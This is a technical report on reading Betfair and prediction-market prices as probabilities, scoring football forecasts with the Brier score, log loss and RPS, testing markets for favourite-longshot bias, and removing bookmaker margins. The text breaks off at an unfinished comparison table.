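# Betting-exchange prices as a benchmark and calibration target for probabilistic forecasts

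## How an exchange price becomes a forecast, and how forecasts are scored

A betting exchange is a marketplace where customers bet against each other at prices they set themselves. Betfair is the largest. Each price implies a probability, so a busy exchange produces a running forecast of every match people bet on.

A modeller can use those prices as a benchmark, by scoring the model's probabilities and the market's on the same matches, or as data, by choosing the model's parameters so that its probabilities reproduce the prices. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (Clegg, Song and Cartlidge, 2026) does both. It takes the strengths of the two teams from Betfair's prices at kick-off, runs a model of goal-scoring forward from there, and compares the model's forecasts with Betfair's in-play prices (those traded during the match) at every minute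 of 280 English Premier League matches. Betfair's prices scored better, at 0.1281 against the model's 0.1325 on a measure where lower is better.

### A bet between two customers

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Karl Whelan, 2026) explains how exchange betting works using a match between Germany and Italy in March 2025. Backing Italy means betting that they win, and laying Italy means betting that they do not win. Betfair quotes decimal odds, which give the total return per unit staked on a winning bet, including the stake. At odds of 4.3, a winning £1 bet returns £4.30, a profit of £3.30.

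Suppose Jim backs Italy for £1 at 4.3. He can do so only because another customer, Alice, has offered to lay Italy at those odds. Betfair takes £1 from Jim and £3.30 from Alice and holds the £4.30 until the match ends. Jim collects all of it if Italy win, and Alice does if they draw or lose. Betfair has no stake in the result and earns a commission on winnings, typically 2% in recent years, which would cut Jim's profit to about £3.23.

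The 2% figure has exceptions. Betfair charges commission on a customer's net profit in each market, at rates that reach 7% for some Australian racing. In January 2025 it also introduced an "Expert Fee" of 20% to 40% for customers whose gross profit over 52 weeks passes £25,000, according to Racing Post's *Betfair to introduce new commission system for 2025* (2024). The people best able to spot a wrong price may therefore pay the most to correct it, so small errors could persist.

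Each outcome has two prices at any moment. A customer could immediately back Italy at 4.3 or lay them at 4.4, or could post an offer at better odds and wait for somebody to accept it. Demand for a bet moves its price. Only £135 was on offer at 4.3, so if one customer had taken it all, the best odds left for backers would have been 4.2.

*Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets* (Whelan, 2026) gives a simple model of why an exchange price might resemble a probability. Everyone stakes one unit and bets whenever the odds look profitable to them. Suppose half the customers put Everton's chance of winning above 50% and half below. Odds of 3.0 then attract many more backers than layers, so the keener backers accept shorter odds until the two sides balance at 2.0, the inverse of the median belief. The relationship between price and belief changes if people bet differently. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi,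 Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a result by the economist Charles Manski, who assumed that traders put all their wealth into the contract they prefer. A price p is then compatible with an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p², which for a price of 50% means anywhere from 25% to 75%. Theory alone therefore does not establish that prices can be read as probabilities, and the case for doing so has to rest on how well past prices have matched outcomes.

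### From odds to probabilities

A bet at decimal odds D breaks even if it wins a fraction 1/D of the time. That fraction is the raw implied probability. For Italy, it is 23.3% at odds of 4.3 and 22.7% at the lay odds of 4.4.

The inverse odds for all the outcomes of a match rarely sum to one. In *Basics of Betting Markets*, Whelan (2026) gives the example of a bookmaker's odds for Tottenham against Aston Villa in January 2026, which were 2.625 for a home win, 3.4 for a draw and 2.5 for an away win. The inverses are 0.381, 0.294 and 0.400, and their sum, called the overround, is 1.075. The bookmaker's margin, the share of stakes it expects to keep, is one minus the inverse of the overround. Here that is 7.0%, slightly less than the 7.5% by which the overround exceeds one. The simplest way to remove the margin is to divide each inverse by the overround, which gives 0.354, 0.274 and 0.372, which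 sum to one.

A bookmaker takes the other side of every bet and builds in a margin by setting odds that pay winners less than the chances would justify. On an exchange, the margin is only what remains after customers have competed to offer better odds. For Germany against Italy, the implied probabilities summed to 100.7% at the back odds and 99% at the lay odds. For England against Serbia in November 2025, Whelan puts the exchange's margin at 1.6% after commission, compared with 4.7% to 8.5% at bookmakers. Because exchange odds contain less margin, the choice of method for removing it matters less.

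Bookmakers generally do not spread their margin evenly over the outcomes. Odds tend to overstate the chances of unlikely outcomes and understate those of likely ones, a pattern called favourite-longshot bias. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, sorted 252,690 bets on European football by implied probability. Bettors lost 17% of their stakes on the tenth of bets with the lowest implied probabilities, which averaged 14%, and 2% on the tenth with the highest, which averaged 63%.

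Whelan (2026), in *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, shows that dividing by the overround fails in a market with favourite-longshot bias because it makes the same proportional correction to every outcome. If the overround implies a 5% loss but bets on the outsider actually lose 17% on average, the calculated probability for the outsider is too high by a factor of 0.95/0.83, or about 1.14. Exchanges seem to have less of this bias, and Whelan found none in Betfair's average pre-match football odds.

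Order-book prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi work like betting exchanges but quote prices differently. A contract pays one dollar if the event happens and trades for between 1 and 99 cents, so its price is already an implied probability. Odds of 4.3 correspond to a price of about 23 cents. A trader who wants to bet against the event buys the No contract instead of laying. In Kalshi's order book, a bid of 42 cents for Yes is equivalent to an offer to sell No at 58 cents. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, or the last traded price if the two are more than ten cents apart. With a best bid of 34 cents and a best offer of 40, the site shows 37%, even though nobody is currently offering to trade at 37 cents.

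### Three scores for one forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a number. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win, and let o₁, o₂ and o₃ be 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the others. Football researchers mostly use these three rules, and for each of them lower is better:

Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + (p₃ − o₃)²

Log loss = −ln(probability given to the result that occurred)

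Ranked probability score (RPS) = ½ [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₁ + p₂ − o₁ − o₂)²]

Aston Villa won 2–1. The forecast of 0.354, 0.274 and 0.372 therefore has a Brier score of 0.354² + 0.274² + 0.628² = 0.595 and a log loss of −ln 0.372 = 0.989. The RPS works on cumulative probabilities, first "home win" and then "home win or draw", and comes to ½ (0.354² + 0.628²) = 0.260. The same forecast would have fared differently had the match ended another way:

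| Result | Brier score | Log loss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.631 | 1.038 | 0.278 |
| Draw | 0.791 | 1.295 | 0.132 |
| Away win (actual) | 0.595 | 0.989 | 0.260 |

This forecast gave the draw the lowest probability, so a draw produces the worst Brier score and the worst log loss of the three results. It also produces by far the best RPS, because the RPS treats the outcomes as ordered, with the draw in the middle. Probability placed on a win for either team is therefore only one step away from a draw.

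Whether that is a virtue is disputed. Constantinou and Fenton argued in 2012 that football forecasts should be scored this way, and the RPS became the usual choice. In one of their examples, the home side wins and the two forecasts for home win, draw and away win are (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) and (0.60, 0.15, 0.25). The Brier score and log loss rate them equal, while the RPS rates the first higher because it puts more probability on the draw. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, objects that one cannot tell from a single result which of two forecasts was better. If the true chance of a home win is 90%, a forecast of 100% still scores better than the correct forecast whenever the home side wins. In his simulations, log loss identified the perfect forecaster from fewer matches than the RPS or the Brier score did. That seems the more relevant test for anyone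 with limited data, though reporting the RPS as well is easy and allows comparison with earlier work.

All three rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Accuracy, the share of matches in which the outcome the forecaster rated most likely occurs, gives no such incentive, because the score is the same whether the forecaster gives the favourite a 51% or a 95% chance.

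Papers use different scoring conventions, so a score is hard to interpret unless its convention is stated. Wheatcroft takes logarithms to base 2, which turns the 0.989 above into 1.43. For a yes-or-no event, many researchers score only the probability of "yes", as (p − o)², which gives half the value of summing the squared errors for both outcomes.

### Calibration and resolution

An average score combines two qualities, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the matches given a 30% chance of a home win should end in one. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event splits exactly into these parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the algebra.

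Group the forecasts by their stated probability. Let group k contain a share wₖ of all forecasts, with stated probability pₖ and observed frequency qₖ, and let b be the overall frequency of the event, the base rate. The average score within a group is

qₖ(pₖ − 1)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

The first term on the right is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. The second is the variance that remains even when pₖ is right. Averaged over all groups, that remaining variance equals b(1 − b) minus the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate. Hence

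Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

or reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. The name "reliability" misleads, because the term measures miscalibration and a good forecaster wants it near zero. Uncertainty depends on the events alone, so no forecaster can change it. A similar split exists for log loss and every other strictly proper score, as *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows.

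Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, applied the decomposition to a goal-scoring model's forecasts of 384 Champions League matches. The model's Brier score for home wins was 0.1849. For draws it was also 0.1849. The components tell the two apart:

| Event | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.0035 | 0.0644 | 0.2458 | 0.1849 |
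| Draw | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 0.1875 | 0.1849 |

The model removed about a quarter of the uncertainty for home wins but 1.4% for draws. Its score for draws looks respectable only because draws are less common and therefore less uncertain. These estimates depend on how the forecasts are grouped. Foulley's figures above use fixed intervals; when he let an algorithm choose the groups, the reliability term for home wins rose from 0.0035 to 0.0116.

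If a forecaster gives every match the base rate, all the forecasts fall into one group whose stated probability equals its observed frequency, so reliability is zero. Resolution is also zero, and the Brier score equals the uncertainty. In Foulley's data, the home side won 167 of the 384 matches. A constant forecast of 43.5% would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.2458, but it would not have distinguished likely home wins from unlikely ones.

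Real forecasts show the same pattern. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, scored several forecasters on 2,660 matches in Italy's Serie A. The market forecast used bookmakers' odds, where possible the closing odds of Pinnacle, a low-margin bookmaker. The Dixon–Coles model estimates each team's attack and defence from past goals, and the base-rate forecaster used only the frequencies of earlier results. Calibration error here is the average gap, over ten groups of forecasts, between the stated probability and the observed frequency of home wins.

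| Forecast | RPS | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.1905 | 0.9620 | 0.5717 | 0.0285 |
| Dixon–Coles model | 0.1972 | 0.9858 | 0.5862 | 0.0208 |
| Base rate | 0.2318 | 1.0846 | 0.6574 | 0.0164 |
| One third each | 0.2340 | 1.0986 | 0.6667 | – |

The market ranks first on every score, the model second and the base rate third. Calibration error reverses this order, so someone who chose a forecaster by calibration alone would pick the base rate, which barely improves on giving each outcome a probability of one third.

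Pitcan also regressed home wins on each forecaster's log-odds. A slope of one indicates good calibration, and a slope above one means that the forecasts are not extreme enough. The model's slope was 0.995 and the market's was 1.103, so he concludes that the market's advantage comes from discrimination, not calibration. The difference in calibration is less certain than the difference in scores. Foulley's slope for home wins had a standard error of 0.13 on 384 matches, which suggests a standard error near 0.05 for a sample of Pitcan's size. The market's slope would then be only about two standard errors above one.

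### Two meanings of "calibration"

In finance, calibrating a model means choosing its parameters so that it reproduces observed prices. In forecasting, calibration means the agreement of stated probabilities with observed frequencies. A study that fits a model to betting odds and then checks its probabilities against results needs both ideas. Clegg and colleagues avoided using one word for both by calling their fitting step "market initialisation". From here on, this report uses "calibration" only in the forecasting sense and "market fitting" for the finance sense.

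A model that matches market prices well does not necessarily forecast outcomes well. Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought Kalshi contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. A model that reproduced those prices exactly would therefore give unlikely events probabilities that were far too high.

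## Deciding whether a market is a strong benchmark

A market is a strong benchmark if its prices have both good calibration and high resolution. Theory helps to explain when to expect this.

### Prices and average beliefs

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) shows that a single price is compatible with a wide range of average beliefs. He assumes that traders care only about expected profit and have limited budgets unrelated to their beliefs. Such traders spend their whole budget on Yes contracts if the price looks even slightly too low, and on No contracts if it looks slightly too high.

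Suppose a Yes contract costs a third of a dollar. One dollar buys three Yes contracts, or one and a half No contracts at two thirds of a dollar each. Each Yes contract must be matched with a No contract, so traders must spend two dollars on No for each dollar they spend on Yes. A third of traders must then think the event's chance is above one third, and the rest must think it is below. In general, the price equals the share of traders who think the event's chance is higher than the price.

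That is consistent with a wide range of average beliefs. If the buyers are certain of the event and the sellers put it just under one third, the average is about 5/9, or 56%. If the buyers put it just over one third and the sellers think it impossible, the average is about 1/9, or 11%.

Two replies questioned the assumption that people stake everything on the slightest edge. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, assume that traders dislike risk, so they bet more as their disagreement with the price grows. The simplest case is logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth is worth the same to the trader. At a price π, a trader with wealth y who believes the event has probability q buys the number of contracts x that maximises

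q ln(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) ln(y − xπ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

A negative x is a bet against the event. Bets for and against must cancel out, so y(q − π), a trader's wealth times the gap between their belief and the price, has to sum to zero over all traders. The price therefore equals the average belief weighted by wealth. If rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs on average, the price equals the simple average belief, whatever the distribution of beliefs.

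He and Treich (2017) proved in *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* that no other utility function shared by all traders gives this equality in general. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that the equality still holds if both beliefs and betting are symmetric, so that a trader whose estimate is ten points above the price buys as much as one whose estimate is ten points below it sells. They expect this mainly when beliefs are centred on 50%.

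When neither condition holds, the direction of the error depends on how much traders dislike risk. Gjerstad finds that, when beliefs are symmetric, traders somewhat less cautious than those with logarithmic utility push the price towards 50%, which produces favourite-longshot bias, while more cautious traders push it away from 50%. The error can be small. In simulations by Wolfers and Zitzewitz with beliefs spread evenly over a ten-point range, the price was typically within one percentage point of the average belief. The gap was larger when beliefs were more dispersed and when the price was near 0% or 100%.

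They also had data on actual beliefs, from a free contest in which people stated a probability for every National Football League game. After they dropped entrants who often answered zero or one, market prices were close to the average stated probability, though a little further from 50%. In 2003, two mock entries that used prices from two prediction markets finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000.

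For someone choosing a benchmark, how well prices predict events matters more than whether they match average beliefs. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) made this point in response to Manski, arguing that the case for prediction markets is that prices predict events well, and that he had not offered a better way to combine what people know. A price could differ from the average belief and still be the best forecast available.

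A laboratory experiment in Mantovani and Filippin (2026), *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, also casts doubt on the theory's account of how prices come to match beliefs. Participants received private clues about whether a hidden state was red or blue and traded a contract that paid out on blue. Some groups traded continuously, while others submitted orders that all settled at one price. The theory requires traders to ignore what they could infer from prices about other people's clues, which should be easier when they cannot watch the trading. Yet prices ended closer to the average belief under continuous trading, and participants' attitudes to risk made no significant difference.

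Betfair also trades continuously, so the result is mildly encouraging for exchange prices. But participants revised their beliefs towards the price they had seen, even when that moved them away from the truth, so growing agreement among traders is weak evidence that a price is right.

Prices may also move too little when news arrives. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) shows that this happens when traders start with different opinions and can stake only limited amounts, even if they learn rationally from the price. The more their initial opinions differ, the larger the effect. In such a market, a model could beat the price by responding more strongly to the same news.

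### A model with two prices

These theories assume that everyone trades at one price, but an exchange shows separate odds for backing and laying. Whelan models the choice between backing and laying directly. He fixes every stake at one unit because bettors with logarithmic utility would often stake a large share of their wealth, whereas the average back bet on Betfair in 2024 was about £13.

The odds for Italy, 4.3 to back and 4.4 to lay, illustrate the model. Suppose that 75% of posted offers find a taker, about the average rate he infers for Betfair, and ignore commission. For each unit staked, a customer who gives Italy a probability p of winning expects to make 4.3p − 1 by backing them immediately and 0.75(4.4p − 1) by posting an offer to back them at 4.4. The two are equal when p is 25%.

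Customers who put Italy's chance above 25% therefore accept odds of 4.3, and those who put it between 22.7% and 25% post an offer to back Italy and wait. By the same calculation, customers who put the chance below 21.3% lay Italy at once, and those between 21.3% and 23.3% offer to lay at 4.3. Anyone between 22.7% and 23.3% is willing to post both offers and try to earn the difference.

The inverse back and lay odds average 23.0%, and the probabilities at which people accept a bet immediately lie at similar distances above and below that average. If beliefs are symmetric, backing and laying balance only when those beliefs are centred near 23%. In the full model, with commission and normally distributed beliefs, the average of the inverse odds stays close to the average belief.

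For the last step, from average belief to true probability, Whelan assumes that customers are right on average, although each may be wrong. His model shows how trading could preserve that accuracy but cannot establish that it exists.

It also explains how a market can get stuck with little trade. If customers accept few of the posted offers, the people posting them want better odds in return for waiting, so the gap between back and lay odds widens and customers accept even fewer. In the model, the middle of the gap remains close to the average belief, so a thin market's price would be less precise but not necessarily biased.

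### Tests against results

Whelan tested the pre-match prediction on 200,622 football matches played between 2022 and 2024. For each home win, draw and away win, he took the last odds traded on Betfair before kick-off and converted them into probabilities by dividing each inverse by the overround. He then estimated

result − probability = α + ψ × probability

where the result is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. If the prices are unbiased, α and ψ are both zero. A positive ψ would indicate favourite-longshot bias, and a negative ψ the reverse.

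The test of unbiasedness, which used 601,866 outcomes, did not reject the hypothesis that the prices were unbiased (p = 0.21). The slope ψ was −0.0041 (standard error 0.0033), and the constant was 0.0020 (standard error 0.0011). The regression gave less weight to outcomes with more random variation and allowed for the link between the three outcomes of a match.

That would be weak evidence from a small sample, but the estimates here are precise enough to rule out a large bias of this kind. According to the fitted line, outcomes priced at 10% happened about 0.16 percentage points more often than their price implied, and those priced at 80% about 0.13 points less often. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is roughly −0.011 to 0.002. Even at the lower end, the errors for outcomes priced at 20% and 80% would differ by only about 0.6 points.

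Whelan describes the p-value as coming from a joint test of the slope and constant, but it seems to test the slope alone. The reported F-statistic of 1.56 has one degree of freedom and equals the square of the slope's t-statistic. Almost all the information about bias is in the slope anyway, because the probabilities and the results of each match both sum to one, so the three errors sum to zero.

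A more serious limit is that a straight-line fit could miss a bias confined to one league or to extreme prices. A test for bias also doesn't measure resolution, so a base-rate forecast would pass it. Showing that exchange prices are a strong benchmark requires comparing them with other good forecasts.

Bookmakers' odds are the obvious comparison for exchange prices. Whelan reports that Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch examined 5,478 matches in Europe's leading leagues and found that Betfair's odds gave more accurate forecasts than bookmakers' odds. In *Market Efficiency in Person‐to‐Person Betting*, Smith, Paton and Vaughan Williams (2006) examined 799 horse races and found significantly less bias on exchanges than in traditional betting. Whelan summarises their result more strongly, saying that the bookmakers' odds showed favourite-longshot bias and Betfair's average odds did not.

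The same researchers later tested predictive value as well as bias in *Do bookmakers possess superior skills to bettors in predicting outcomes?* (Smith, Paton and Williams, 2009). They found that exchange odds predicted British races better than bookmakers' odds in markets with high liquidity, where customers can bet large sums without moving the price much. This finding gives no reason to expect the same advantage in markets with low liquidity.

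Reade (2014), in *Information and predictability*, interpreted the earlier research more cautiously, as showing that exchanges offered better odds and more liquidity but not necessarily better forecasts. He also noted that constantly changing exchange prices force bookmakers to keep updating their own. An advantage measured in the 2000s may therefore have shrunk as bookmakers learned from the exchange, and a low-margin bookmaker's closing odds could now be a comparable benchmark.

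The main dissent on pre-match prices comes from Angelini and two colleagues, who studied 1,004 English Premier League matches on Betfair. They concluded that the odds slightly overstated favourites' chances, the reverse of the usual bias. Whelan replies that the sample may have been too small or unrepresentative.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of matches, so if he had run his regression on only 1,004 matches, the slope's standard error would have been about 0.047, fourteen times the one he obtained. The slope would then have to be about 0.09 in absolute value to be statistically significant, which is far outside the range consistent with his full sample.

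But that range describes an average over many leagues. The dissenting study was already circulating in 2019, so its matches were older than Whelan's. Premier League prices could have been biased then but not now, or they could still have a bias that is hidden when they are averaged with 200,000 other matches. Running the regression on only the Premier League matches in the newer data would help to separate these explanations. Until someone does, the larger study is the better guide to Betfair's prices in general, and a modeller who works on one league should test that league.

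### Where prices are weaker

Wolfers and Zitzewitz expected prices to be less reliable near 0 and 1, when traders' beliefs vary widely, when something restricts trading, and when traders are unusually willing to take risks. The closing minutes of a football match plausibly combine extreme prices with excited bettors, and Betfair's prices are inaccurate then.

Whelan looked at bets placed at six points during each match. Fifteen minutes after kick-off, returns were close to pre-match returns. By 105 minutes after kick-off, or about the 87th minute on the match clock, bettors who accepted offers on the least likely tenth of outcomes lost about 70% of their stakes. Bettors who posted their own offers to back longshots lost almost as much, so the gap between back and lay odds cannot explain the losses. Accepting offers on strong favourites in the second half produced small profits.

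Ignoring commission, a 70% loss means the outcome happens only 30% as often as the odds imply, so an outcome priced at 5% would really have a 1.5% chance. The difference is only 3.5 percentage points, but forecasting 5% instead of 1.5% raises the expected log loss from 0.078 to about 0.095.

A model could therefore outscore the market late in a match just by giving every longshot a lower probability, without using any extra information about football. A score averaged over all 90 minutes would hide the source of that advantage, so a separate score for the final stretch is useful.

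Whelan links the pattern to earlier work by Lionel Page, who studied 1,100 American sports markets on the exchange InTrade and found large losses on longshots in the last 15 minutes of games. Bettors seem to overestimate the chance of a late comeback. This may be because they are excited or have to decide quickly, which would explain why the bias is absent before kick-off, but neither study isolates the cause.

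Other in-play evidence is mixed. Croxson and Reade studied 160 matches with a goal just before half-time and found no way to profit from Betfair's reaction during the break. Angelini and colleagues found that prices overstated the importance of a first goal by the favourite and understated that of one by the outsider. In-play prices may therefore be a good benchmark only at some moments in a match.

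#### Exact scores

The exact-score market has many more outcomes than the 1X2 market and attracts less money. *Betting markets for English Premier League results and scorelines* (Reade, Singleton and Vaughan Williams, 2020) estimates that for every £1 customers bet on the result of major matches on Betfair in 2019, they bet about 20p on the exact score and about 70p on total goals.

One study tested a standard goal-scoring model on 760 Premier League matches from two seasons. For each round, it estimated the model on the previous year's matches and calculated a probability for every score. It compared these probabilities with average odds from 51 bookmakers and one small exchange, Matchbook, so the results are almost entirely about bookmakers.

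The bookmakers' odds overstated the chances of rare scores such as 4–4. When the researchers regressed outcomes on the implied probabilities, the slope was 1.16, whereas an unbiased forecast would give a slope of 1. They also found that the model's probabilities clearly explained the bookmakers' errors (t-statistic 8.77), while the bookmakers' probabilities explained little of the model's errors (t-statistic 1.80, below the threshold of 3.8 they used for a sample of 61,560 scores).

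They conclude that the model was the better forecaster of exact scores, but part of its advantage may have come from the bookmakers' bias. If common scores happen more often than the odds imply and rare scores less often, any sensible estimate of how common a score is will help explain the errors in the odds. The test does not show how much the model would add after a simple correction for that bias.

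The model also did not make money reliably. The bookmakers' inverse odds summed to about 1.12 for exact scores, compared with 1.04 for results, and betting on the model's predicted scores lost more than 25% in the second season. A price can therefore be a weak forecast even when nobody can easily profit from its errors. It is unclear from the study whether Betfair's exact-score prices have the same weakness, so anyone using them should check.

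The bookmakers' probabilities for match results showed no general bias, so the price for a match's winner can be a strong benchmark even if the price for its score is a weak one.

#### Elections

Elections provide far fewer results. According to Gjerstad, the Iowa Political Stock Market predicted the 1988 US presidential result more accurately than all the major polls. But raw polls are easier to beat than a model that combines many polls and allows for their usual errors.

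The 2015 UK general election produced 650 constituency results, but betting on individual seats was thin and the results were not independent. National polls pointed to a close race, but the Conservatives won a majority. An error in measuring their national support would affect many seats in the same direction, so the 650 results provide much less evidence than 650 unrelated football matches. A model that adjusts every seat for the same national swing might also use information that bettors in a thin local market have overlooked.

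Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket gave Donald Trump about a 60% chance of winning, while the best-known poll-based models had the race close to even. Trump won, so the market scored better. Critics who distrusted the market had pointed to one trader who had staked tens of millions of dollars on him. The logarithmic model above weights each trader's belief by wealth, so a large bet could have moved the price towards the truth or away from it, depending on what the trader knew.

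The election result cannot settle which forecast was better. Suppose Trump's true chance of winning was 60% and similar elections could be repeated. A forecast of 60% would beat one of 50% by an average of 0.020 in log loss, but the difference in any single election would have a standard deviation of 0.199. It would take nearly 400 independent elections for the average advantage to reach two standard errors. Adding the results for individual states would help only a little, because states often share polling errors.

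### A checklist

These checks apply to the market a modeller wants to use, because heavy trading on the winner of a match is little evidence that the exact-score market for the same match is a strong benchmark.

1. Check how much money customers have matched, and how much is on offer now. Betfair had matched £70,807 when it showed only £135 available to back Italy at 4.3. There is no general threshold for a good forecast, so scoring busy and quiet markets separately is safer than choosing one in advance.

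2. Convert the back and lay odds into probabilities and look at the gap. For Italy at 4.3 and 4.4, it is about half a percentage point. If the gap is five points, a model that differs from the midpoint by two has not clearly disagreed with the market. Betfair handles about 90% of betting on exchanges, and its smaller competitors typically have wider gaps.

3. Make sure that traders could act on late news, such as injuries and team line-ups, before the price was recorded. Some events also attract more news than others. Reade found that the Premier League had more than a hundred times as many Google searches as English football's fifth division. He found that events with more available information tended to be forecast better, although matches in the top division may also be easier to predict.

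4. Count the past events that resemble the one being forecast, and consider whether their results are independent. Thousands of football matches can reveal a modest bias. A handful of elections cannot, even if each has hundreds of local results.

5. Read the rule that decides which bets win. A market on a knockout match may count only the result after 90 minutes, while a model may forecast which team goes through after extra time and penalties. Both could then be accurate and still give different probabilities.

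6. Test the market for bias on its own history before using it as a standard. Whelan's regression is a good start, run separately for each league and for pre-match and late in-play prices. Judging by his standard error, about 3,500 matches would make a slope of 0.05 two standard errors from zero. A slope that large means the errors at 20% and 80% differ by three percentage points. If the test finds a bias, the modeller can estimate a correction from earlier matches and apply it to the prices. A model that beats only the uncorrected prices may have found nothing beyond that bias.

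## Turning quoted prices into probabilities

Before comparing a model with a market, a modeller must choose which exchange prices to use and how to make the resulting probabilities sum to one. On an exchange, the choice of price usually matters more.

### Which price to read

Each outcome has a best back price, a best lay price, a midpoint between them and a last traded price. In Whelan's model, the inverse back odds slightly overstate an outcome's probability and the inverse lay odds slightly understate it, which supports using the midpoint. For Germany against Italy, the probabilities implied by the three midpoints sum to about 0.999, so they need almost no adjustment.

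Averaging the probabilities implied by the back and lay prices is better than averaging the odds, because it gives the same answer whether the odds are for a runner to win or to lose. Suppose an outsider is 50 to back and 100 to lay. The inverses are 2% and 1%, which average 1.5%. Averaging the odds gives 75, or 1.33%, but converting the same two prices into odds on the outsider losing and averaging those gives it a 1.50% chance of winning.

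Calculating a midpoint requires a record of the offers on both sides. Betfair's free historical files contain only the last traded price for each minute, so many researchers use that instead. Whelan expects about half of last trades to be at the back odds and half at the lay odds, so the errors should cancel over many matches. In his data, the sum of the inverse last traded odds differed from one by only 0.003 on average.

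The errors need not cancel within a single match. If the last trades on Germany and the draw were at the back odds of 1.93 and 3.9, Italy's normalised probability would be 23.1% after a last trade at 4.3 and 22.7% after one at 4.4, a difference due only to which side the last customer took.

The last traded price can also be out of date. In the Premier League data that Clegg and colleagues used, 96% of prices had traded within a minute of the moment they were meant to represent. That share would probably be lower in a lower division, so it is worth recording the age of each trade and leaving out prices that are too old.

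#### Prices around a suspension

Betfair suspends in-play markets after goals, penalties and red cards, and cancels the outstanding offers. Trades just before or after a suspension can therefore be unrepresentative, as can trades late in a match when little money is on offer. The midpoint can also be unreliable just after the market reopens, because the first offers may be far apart.

To remove prices that jumped and immediately returned, Clegg and colleagues replaced a price with the preceding one if its implied probability differed by at least 0.05 from those in both neighbouring minutes. Requiring a gap on both sides preserves lasting changes, such as those after a goal, when the price stays near its new level. The rule replaced 110 of 42,874 in-play prices from the 2024/25 season. They also dropped three minutes in which Betfair did not quote all three outcomes.

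Lower cutoffs made Betfair's RPS worse, which suggests that those cutoffs removed real price movements. Choosing a cutoff this way favours the market slightly, but the effect must be small. Even if all 110 replacements fell within the 27,710 minutes evaluated, and each changed that minute's RPS by 0.1, the average would move by only 0.0004, compared with Betfair's lead of 0.0044 over the model.

Live users can't apply the rule until they know the next minute's price. Even after cleaning, the last traded price is a record of someone else's bet. It can serve as a forecast, but a simulation of betting profits needs prices that were on offer.

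### Three ways to remove the margin

Let rᵢ be the inverse odds for outcome i and R their sum, the overround. The three common methods are

Normalisation: pᵢ = rᵢ / R

Power: pᵢ = rᵢ^k, with k chosen so that the probabilities sum to one

Shin: pᵢ = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)rᵢ²/R) − z] / (2(1 − z)), with z chosen so that the probabilities sum to one

Normalisation is correct if every bet on the match has the same expected return. Hegarty and Whelan explain that if every bet has the same expected payout μ, then pᵢ times the odds equals μ for every outcome, and since the probabilities sum to one, μ must be 1/R. In their data, this assumption fails for bookmakers, because bettors lost far more on longshots than on favourites.

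The power method allows for that pattern. When R is above one, k is also above one, and raising numbers to that power shrinks small ones by a larger proportion than large ones. The method assumes that the same exponent applies to every outcome, with no other adjustment.

Shin's method comes from an economic model of a bookmaker who fears insiders. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, sets out the derivation. The bookmaker knows the true probabilities. A fraction z of bettors know the winner in advance, and everyone else is certain that one particular competitor will win and pays no attention to the odds. The share of these other bettors who back competitor i happens to equal pᵢ. With odds Oᵢ and total stakes of one, the bookmaker's expected profit is

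1 − Σ [zpᵢ + (1 − z)pᵢ²] Oᵢ

The insiders' term contains pᵢ because they collect whenever i wins. The other term contains pᵢ² because i must win and only a share pᵢ of the other bettors backed it. If competition limits the overround to R, the most profitable inverse odds are proportional to the square root of the expression in brackets. Assuming that the bookmaker makes no profit on average then gives

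(1 − z)pᵢ² + zpᵢ = rᵢ²/R

and the positive solution is the formula above. For an outsider, pᵢ² is tiny and the insiders' term dominates, so the bookmaker shortens the outsider's odds by a larger proportion. Inverting the formula undoes this.

The assumptions are hard to accept for modern betting. Flutter, which owns the bookmaker Paddy Power, reported keeping 11.8% of stakes in its UK and Irish sportsbook in 2023, so the assumption of zero profit is clearly wrong. Whelan shows that the formula gives a positive z even for a bookmaker with no insiders among its customers. In an evenly matched two-way contest with an overround of 1.05, for example, it would give such a bookmaker a z of 5%. Treating z as a parameter that absorbs the margin is safer than treating it as an estimate of insider betting. The formula could still produce good probabilities, but they have to be checked against results.

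### Germany against Italy at two margins

Betfair's back odds were 1.93 for Germany, 3.9 for the draw and 4.3 for Italy. Their inverses are 0.518, 0.256 and 0.233, which sum to 1.007. Dividing each inverse by this sum gives probabilities of 51.4%, 25.5% and 23.1%.

Now suppose a bookmaker offered 1.85, 3.75 and 4.1 on the same match. Those inverses sum to 1.051, a margin of about 5%. The table gives the probabilities for Germany, the draw and Italy, in per cent:

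| Method | Exchange odds | Bookmaker odds |
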